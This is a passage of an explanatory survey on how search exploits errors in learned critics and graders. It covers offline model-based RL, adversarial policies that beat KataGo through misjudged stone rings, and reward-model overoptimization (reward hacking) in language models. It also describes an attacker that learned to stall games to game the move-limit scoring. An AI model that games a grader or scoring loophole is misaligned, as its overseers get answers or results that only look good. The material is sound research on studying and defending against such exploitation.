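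With a world model, the agent can simulate actions that aren't in the dataset, so the critic no longer has to extrapolate to them. But the critic now has to extrapolate to unfamiliar states at the end of each rollout, which causes the same kind of failure.

### Ordinary rewards and enormous values

In runs with the learned model and no penalty, the critic's values on walker2d medium-expert grew beyond 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its per-step size, so if the policy had been exploiting false rewards in the model, those rewards would have had to be about 100 million per step.

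| Dataset | Average reward per step in the learned model | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The imagined rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so they cannot explain why the value estimates exploded. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the policy would behave with a sound critic. Small errors in the predicted rewards have little influence on a policy that follows wildly inflated values, but they might matter once the values are no longer inflated. A model can also predict the reward correctly but get the next state wrong.

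For a cleaner test, Sims and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves around a two-dimensional plane. Each step adds the agent's action to its position, and the program uses these true dynamics. Rollouts start inside a small square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30.

Performance improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training). The policy then increasingly steered toward states whose values the critic had not learned. After about 160 epochs it reached the edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

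The researchers then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states over training, and the policy learned the task. Wrong values at those states therefore caused the failure in this task. Making the same correction on Hopper or Walker2d would require already knowing the true values, so the evidence for this explanation is less direct for those robots.

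### Taking the minimum over more critics

The remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), leaves the world model alone and makes the critic cautious. It drops the uncertainty penalty and trains N critics, each towards the target

y = r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state. This is the minimum over many critics that An and colleagues used without a world model, and RAVL also adopts their term for keeping the critics diverse. It needs ten critics on every dataset except hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30.

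The critics' minimum value is low at an edge-of-reach state if they disagree there. In the plane task, they disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

Without a world model, the same minimum keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. RAVL's critics also train on the actions the policy takes inside the world model, so the minimum mainly penalizes unfamiliar states and the policy can move further from the recorded behaviour.

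The next table averages the three datasets for each robot.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL works with both the learned and the true dynamics. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the researchers tuned the strength of its diversity term for each dataset, while the other methods had no defence left to tune once their penalty was zero.

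With learned dynamics, RAVL averages 77.3 over all 12 datasets, including those recorded from random behaviour. MOBILE averages 80.0, and EDAC, the version without a world model, averages 76.0. On average, the world model adds little to a cautious critic, although it helps on the half-cheetah, where RAVL scores 78.7 on the medium dataset and EDAC scores 65.9. Even perfect dynamics raise RAVL's average on the nine datasets in the table by only about two points.

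### What the penalties were doing

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties work mainly by lowering the values of edge-of-reach states, an effect their designers did not intend. These states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain. MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread among RAVL's critics on the three datasets the team checked, with coefficients of 0.49 (Hopper), 0.43 (Walker2d) and 0.27 (half-cheetah).

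The correlation suggests that a penalty on model uncertainty also reduces overestimated values at the edge, but a minimum over critics may equally give some protection against model errors. RAVL's good scores with learned dynamics therefore don't prove that model errors were harmless. The swap to the true dynamics shows that the procedure needs some form of pessimism even when the model is perfect, at least on Hopper and Walker2d.

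The test is also artificial in one respect, because someone with a perfect model would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps, and full-length rollouts would remove the edge. The result is a practical warning for people who improve their model but leave the rollout length unchanged, which is easy to do when they have no environment to tune it in.

Sims and colleagues say that the dynamics of the main offline benchmarks are easy to learn accurately, and they accept that model errors could be a significant problem elsewhere. Their results on V-D4RL, a benchmark where the agent sees only images, suggest that they can be. They kept the model-uncertainty penalty in RAVL there because it performed better with the penalty. Adding the critics raised the average score only from 35.5 to 37.6, well within the spread of the results. Singh's rebuilt robot simulators, which almost never predicted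 a fall, are a clearer case of model error.

Less data also makes the dynamics harder to learn. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on 100 episodes from each MuJoCo dataset instead of the original 1,000. It focuses on detecting when a rollout becomes unrealistic, by measuring how far the imagined trajectory is from the recorded ones. It reports that fixed rollout lengths help in some environments but not others. Without a swap to the true dynamics at this data size, it is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from the model and how much from the critic.

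### Longer rollouts without a penalty

If the problem lies at the end of the rollout, longer rollouts should help. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* provides the closest independent test. Its agent has no penalty, and each rollout continues until the disagreement among 100 networks exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a quantile of the disagreement on the recorded data, so a quantile of 1.0 sets it to the largest disagreement found there.

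| Threshold quantile | Average D4RL score on 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 1.0 | 80.1 |

With the loosest threshold, many rollouts lasted between 64 and 512 steps. With the strictest threshold, scores on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks fell to 5 or less, and the critic's value estimates were far above the policies' actual returns. If model errors had been the main problem, the longer rollouts should have done worse.

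They did better because an error in the last state's value is discounted at every step. Ni and colleagues, extending the analysis of Sims and colleagues, derive a bound in which an error ε in that value contributes at most γᴴε to the first state's value after H steps. At γ = 0.99, that is 95% of the error after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. As H grows, the target depends more on predicted rewards, which are accurate if the model is good.

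The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Ni's team tuned the other settings for the loosest threshold. Model errors also still mattered. Without a normalization layer in the networks, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps. A weak uncertainty penalty hardly changed the average score and a strong one lowered it to 57.4, but on hopper-medium a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts apparently still need pessimism on some datasets.

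*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes rollout length as a trade-off between the critic's bias, which accumulates with short rollouts, and the model's errors, which accumulate with long ones. Its model predicts the outcome of several actions at once, so a long rollout needs fewer predictions.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still gives the original explanation, attributing the poor results of unpenalized methods to inevitable model errors. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports that accounting for model uncertainty reduces exploitation in agents that keep collecting data. Its method taught a one-wheeled robot to race after 11 minutes of real driving, and the robot clearly beat a conventional controller. The method also allows much longer rollouts than earlier methods did, so the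 gain could come from fewer model errors, less reliance on the critic, or both.

### The critic as the thing exploited

In the runs with true dynamics, the policy still exploited errors in the learned critic by seeking out states whose value the critic overestimated. These overestimates had the same effect as the false physics in earlier sections. A perfect world model removes errors in the dynamics but not in the value function.

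Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in agents that learn online. They had MR.Q, which normally acts through a policy network, choose actions with a three-step MPPI search that used a critic to value the last predicted state. Search cut MR.Q's normalized score on five MuJoCo robots from 1.46 to 0.67, even though its learned dynamics were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which benefits from the same search on most tasks. The search now chose the actions in the agent's data, while the critic's training targets still used the policy network's actions, and the critic's estimates rose well above the returns the agent earned.

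A new version, whose main change was to take the minimum over ten critics in both the training targets and the search, scored 1.54. Its score fell by 0.63 when it used two critics instead of ten. The half-cheetah had still performed well on two datasets when the true dynamics replaced the learned ones, but adding search to MR.Q without the minimum over the larger set of critics lowered the half-cheetah's return by 8,395 points, the largest loss on any of the five robots.

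## Go programs beaten through errors in their value networks

Sims and colleagues gave their policies the true dynamics, but the policies still failed because a learned critic overestimated the value of some states. Programs that play the board game Go also combine exact rules with learned values. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and later programs are stronger. Yet *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of these later programs, KataGo, in 2022. His method came from a computer opponent that had learned to lead KataGo into positions its value network evaluates incorrectly.

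In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learns only from games against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move and is trained to match the moves that a search favors. The value output is a critic that estimates the chance of winning from a position and is trained on the results of the self-play games.

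To choose a move, KataGo runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. Add this position and let the value network estimate the chance of winning from it. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead.
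3. Include the new value in the average of every position on the path.
4. Repeat for a set number of positions, called visits, and then usually play the move that received the most visits.

On KataGo's turns in the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest

average value + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

where p is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits the move has received, N is the number for the position before it, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the lowest total.

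Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with an average value of 0.95, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.95 + 0.07 = 1.02. A move with an average value of 0.90, a probability of 0.3 and 15 visits scores 0.90 + 0.19 = 1.09, so the search visits the second move next. The added term shrinks as a move gets more visits, which keeps the search from settling too early on one line of play.

The search uses the real rules of Go, so it makes no errors about which moves are legal or which stones are captured. But a game often lasts more than 200 moves, and the search rarely reaches the end of one. Almost every value in the tree is therefore the network's estimate for an unfinished position.

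### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an opponent, called an adversarial policy, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

1. The attacker starts with random weights and a small network, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40.
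2. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only the attacker's own moves enter its training data.
3. It also chooses moves by tree search. On KataGo's turns, the search asks KataGo's policy network for the reply, because the attacker's own network would predict the wrong opponent.
4. Training begins against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. When the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the strongest version with more and more search.

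The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules used in training, a player gets no credit for an area in which enemy stones remain, even if those stones could not survive. KataGo passed with such stones still on the board, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but KataGo won 1.2% of them.

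Wang's team then patched KataGo so that it would not pass while useful moves remained, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The team trained a second attacker against the patched program, and this one used an entirely different method. The second attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it also beat the unpatched version.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
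|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays every human when it searches with about 128 visits or more per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on Wang's team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A player generally stronger than KataGo would not lose to novices, so Wang and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the attacker exploits a specific weakness.

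### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker usually wins in the same way.

1. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring around it.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move. Wang and colleagues say that even someone who has played for only a few months might find such a move.

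In one game, KataGo searched with 1,600 visits. Its estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and the attacker began to surround KataGo's ring of stones at about move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the game continued for another 109 moves after that.

In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. By then KataGo usually can't save the ring. In some games its estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss, while the attacker's estimate changes much more slowly.

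David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may misjudge rings of stones because it counts the same liberties more than once. The network passes information from each point of the board to its neighbours, layer by layer, and may not detect when information travelling round a ring has returned to its starting point. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with six or nine.

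Wang's team tested whether the ring itself causes the error. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The change barely affected the score, the safety of the groups or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Two or three channels (sets of units that each cover the whole board) in the 26th layer reacted strongly to the difference. These results link the error to rings, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice.

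Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so the self-play data contain few examples. Both players also use the same network. If it fails to detect that a ring is in danger, neither player will try to capture the ring, and the value network is never trained on games lost that way.

### Attacks by hand and on other programs

Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

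A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, puts Pelrine at about sixth dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. The project's page *Human games* records that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the ring attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The trained attacker transferred less well than its strategy did. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are still remarkable, because the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted every reply with KataGo's network, whereas Pelrine could adjust to his opponent's actual moves.

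### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against the newest network playing without search. Wang's team then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as the original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

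Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest and tested three defences.

Tseng's team attacked KataGo's official networks from December 2023 and May 2024, after Wu had spent a year or more training KataGo on attack positions. One new attacker used a trick that involved no ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A group that had seemed dead then came back to life. Wu added positions from this attacker and from a new ring attacker to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the first attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the second's from 65% to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another ring attacker that beat the May 2024 network.

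The experiment started from the 2022 KataGo network and alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was being trained, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play.

Every program known to be vulnerable probably used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and the test might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

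The table shows how newly trained attackers performed. The last column gives each attacker's total training compute as a percentage of its target's. The first row gives the original attack for comparison. Its figure is 10% here instead of Wang's 14% because Tseng's team used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
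|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
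| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, but they made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Every win rate against a defended program is below the original attack's 97%, although differences in search make the rows hard to compare directly. Most of the 9% of compute listed for the May 2024 attacker went into earlier attackers. Adapting the last of them took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of the compute used to train the network that the May 2024 attacker beat.

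In each of the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games with 256 visits. The next attacker changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. To a person these variations look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but the network did not generalize from one to the next. The training also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With equal search, the hardened program lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from.

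The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. But the program had received far less training than KataGo, and its attacker used more than four times as much compute as the program. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would need. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, where a program's only opponent shares its habits. They propose training against a wider variety of attackers or a population of different players. They did not test the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onwards.

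### Search by an opponent and search under true rules

In the earlier sections, an agent's own search found the errors in its model or critic. KataGo's search may also favour overrated positions, but the main optimizer here is an outside opponent that learned where KataGo's judgement fails by training over about a million games. The error rarely matters against ordinary opponents, and KataGo remains far stronger than any human. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

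The attacker also trains on real results, decided by the rules of the game, so it cannot benefit from a false prediction of its own success. Tseng's team found one loophole. During training, the attacker that later discovered the two-stone gift learned to prolong games until they reached a move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The team first counted such games as losses, then penalized them more than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped.

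More search by KataGo makes the attack less successful. KataGo's search follows the true rules of Go, so a long enough search reaches positions where the ring has already been captured and the network can no longer misjudge it. In contrast, when Tian and colleagues let CEM search for longer on the Wall task, it solved fewer problems, because the extra search exploited errors in the predicted states.

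Search might also lower the attacker's win rate for other reasons. For example, the attacker predicts KataGo's replies without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. Wang's team therefore tested individual positions, taking KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it lost. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

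The attacker can set up the capture so that KataGo must search deeper to avoid it. In 25 games against KataGo with little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves after. If a search had to consider ten possibilities at each move, there would be a million sequences of six moves and 100 million of eight. Tree search examines far fewer because its networks guide it toward certain moves, but the same networks misjudge the ring. If they rate the position as safe, the search will probably give few visits to the line that leads to the capture.

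Wang's team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Enough search would eventually correct the error, but these positions need more search than any practical program can do.

If the rules were learned as well, search could not offer even that guarantee. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies such a case, a sequence model that learns to predict the moves of a board game. An attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One version of the attacker picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small additional network that reads the board position from the model's internal state, and picks the move that causes the largest error in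 that reading. A program that searched with such a model could follow lines of play that the real game does not allow, so looking further ahead might never reach the real capture.

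## Language models searched against learned graders

KataGo can correct its value network's errors by searching further, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers of language models have no such rules for determining whether a written answer is helpful, so they train a second network, a grader, to score the model's text, and then search for text that scores well. Like the learned critics in the earlier sections, the grader has errors that a long search can find.

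A language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to the probabilities it predicts. It can therefore give many different answers to the same question, and a search can choose among them.

### Grading a whole answer or a single step

A reward model scores a complete answer. It learns from people's comparisons, with the loss that Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapted for world models.

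A process reward model scores each step of an unfinished solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one for mathematics without human labels. They had the language model continue from each step of a solution and used the results to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer from there. A score of 0.6 for a partial solution is a prediction that about 60% of attempts to finish it would succeed. The process reward model is therefore a value function whose states are partial solutions.

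The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n complete answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Beam search uses a process reward model at every step. Snell's version can run with 16 candidates and a beam width of 4.

1. Sample 16 possible first steps.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
3. Keep the four with the highest scores.
4. Sample four next steps for each of these, which gives 16 candidates again.
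5. Repeat from the second step until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.

The program then adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If three solutions that score 0.4 each agree on an answer, they beat a single solution that scores 0.9, which gives some protection against one overrated solution.

Beam search optimizes much harder than best-of-n. Best-of-256 picks roughly the top one in 256 answers. Beam search that keeps the best quarter of the candidates at each of ten steps can find solutions as rare as one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

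### A large grader in place of the truth

Measuring how a search changes the true quality of answers takes many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold grader, defined the true score.
2. For 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold grader's scores decided which answer counted as better.
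3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues call them proxies.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning then raised the proxy's score, and the researchers recorded the gold score of the resulting answers.

The proxy score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao's team calls this overoptimization. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

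gold score = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL

The score is 0 for the unsearched model's average answer and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the search has moved the model's answers from its ordinary ones. It is the average, over the answers that the search returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely the search has made each one. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and the derivation is short. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given one. A single random answer has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The average logarithm of this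 density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the winner. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and d is about 1.35. The next table continues the example with the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled | KL in nats | d | Gold score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
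| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the possible gain, and increasing the number beyond 147 makes the answers worse.

Gao's team chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the search could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

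Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 sampled answers, the proxy grader scored "A sponge", the riddle's usual answer, highest at 0.23, and the gold grader gave it 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold grader. At 30,000 samples it was a pothole, which scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold grader, higher than the sponge on both. The experiment measures the gap between two learned graders, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

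### Why the gold score turns down

Random errors alone would not produce this curve. If the proxy's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real on average. The chosen answer is then worse than its proxy score suggests, an effect called the optimizer's curse, but it still improves with more search. For the gold score to fall, the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao's team suspects this happens when answers are unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep giving higher scores for length far beyond the point where it helps.

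An imperfect grader does not always make true task performance fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, as with world models, the ranking stays the same if the grader makes the same error on every candidate.

Training a language model against the proxy with PPO also made the gold score rise and then fall, but the curve was d · (α − β · log d) and the model moved much further from its starting point for the same gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the language model on the comparisons with no separate reward model, so leaving out the grader does not remove the problem. Correcting for answer length did not remove it either.

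### Search through a chain of reasoning

Snell and colleagues tested search on 500 competition math problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained their first process reward model on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, and even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's. The grader they trained on PaLM 2's own attempts worked better.

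They compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 sampled solutions. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and best-of-n often overtook it. The result depended on how hard the problem was, which they defined by how often the language model solved it unaided.

| Difficulty | Result of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| Easiest two of five levels | Beam search got worse, while best-of-n did not |
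| Third and fourth levels | Beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n |
| Hardest level | No method made much progress |

Searching against a learned grader helps more on hard problems, where the model rarely samples a correct solution and even an imperfect grader is useful. On easy problems, most samples are already correct, so search is more likely to make the result worse than better.

Beam search favoured some solutions that were only one or two steps long and others that ended in filler. In a problem about converting between invented units, one solution reached the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92, and was followed by several more steps repeating that the problem was finished, most of them scoring about 0.90. A process reward model predicts whether a solution will end correctly, so a step that adds nothing to a finished solution keeps the high score. In another example, about a geometric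 series, the surviving solution contained the irrelevant and false claim that the decimal expansion of 255/512, which is 0.498046875, has no 7s.

Lookahead search did worse than the other two methods. Before scoring a step, it generates up to k further steps and uses the grader's score for the last one, which should be more accurate. Snell's team attributes the poor result partly to exploitation, since lookahead is the strongest optimizer. But they also counted the extra steps against its budget, so at k = 3 a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of exploitation from that of the smaller search.

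Search fails sooner with a weaker grader. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) used beam search with two graders, a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how improbable the language model finds its own text. With the process reward model, all three language models did best at a beam width of 4. With perplexity, none gained from any width above 1. On high-school biology questions, one model scored 63.0% with a single sample and 59.7% with a beam width of 4. The proposed explanation is that, with such a poor grader, even one wrong candidate can mislead the search.

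Searching with a good grader can still be effective. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, searched against process reward models, beat one with 405 billion on two sets of mathematics problems. The best method varied with the language model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem, as Snell's team had also found.

### Ensembles of reward models

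The defences resemble those for world models and critics, and the first is an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) ran an experiment like Gao's, with reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples per question. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization when it ranked answers by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Ranking by the plain average did not prevent overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the lowest and penalized scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

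Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three output layers on one network and got gold scores similar to those of three separate networks. The proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold grader had 6.7 billion.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. Ensembles beat single reward models in its tests, and worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But some kinds of exploitation remained because all the members made similar errors. The five predictors that Tian's team trained for Wall probably did too.

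The two studies may differ partly because they define error differently. When a gold grader defines the truth, a bias that it passes on to every proxy counts as quality. Eisenstein's team also examined the answers themselves, which can reveal such a bias.

### Limits on the strength of the search

Another defence is to search less. Gao's team tried this in reinforcement learning by penalising KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

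The obvious way to limit best-of-n is to use a smaller n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied two gentler versions of the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

- **Soft best-of-n** picks an answer at random, with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). If two answers score 1 and 2 and λ is 1, the second wins 73% of the time. A λ of 0 ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.
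- **Best-of-Poisson** draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average. With this single setting, it comes very close to the highest proxy score possible at a given KL.

The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the setting at which the true score peaks. It relies on a theorem that the true score changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger, so the score can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily.

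The theorem claims at most one turning point for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true score under best-of-n is then 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with fifty and 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the claim holds if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. HedgeTune also needs sample answers with known true scores.

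Retraining the proxy on new labels allows a longer search. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining in k rounds would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, assuming the constants stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which retraining slowed overoptimization but helped less with each round.

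### Pessimistic scores

Instead of limiting the whole search, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers by the same language model. On unfamiliar answers its predictions should be worse, so they subtract its error:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ · (prediction error)²

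They sampled up to 512 answers per question from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
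| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

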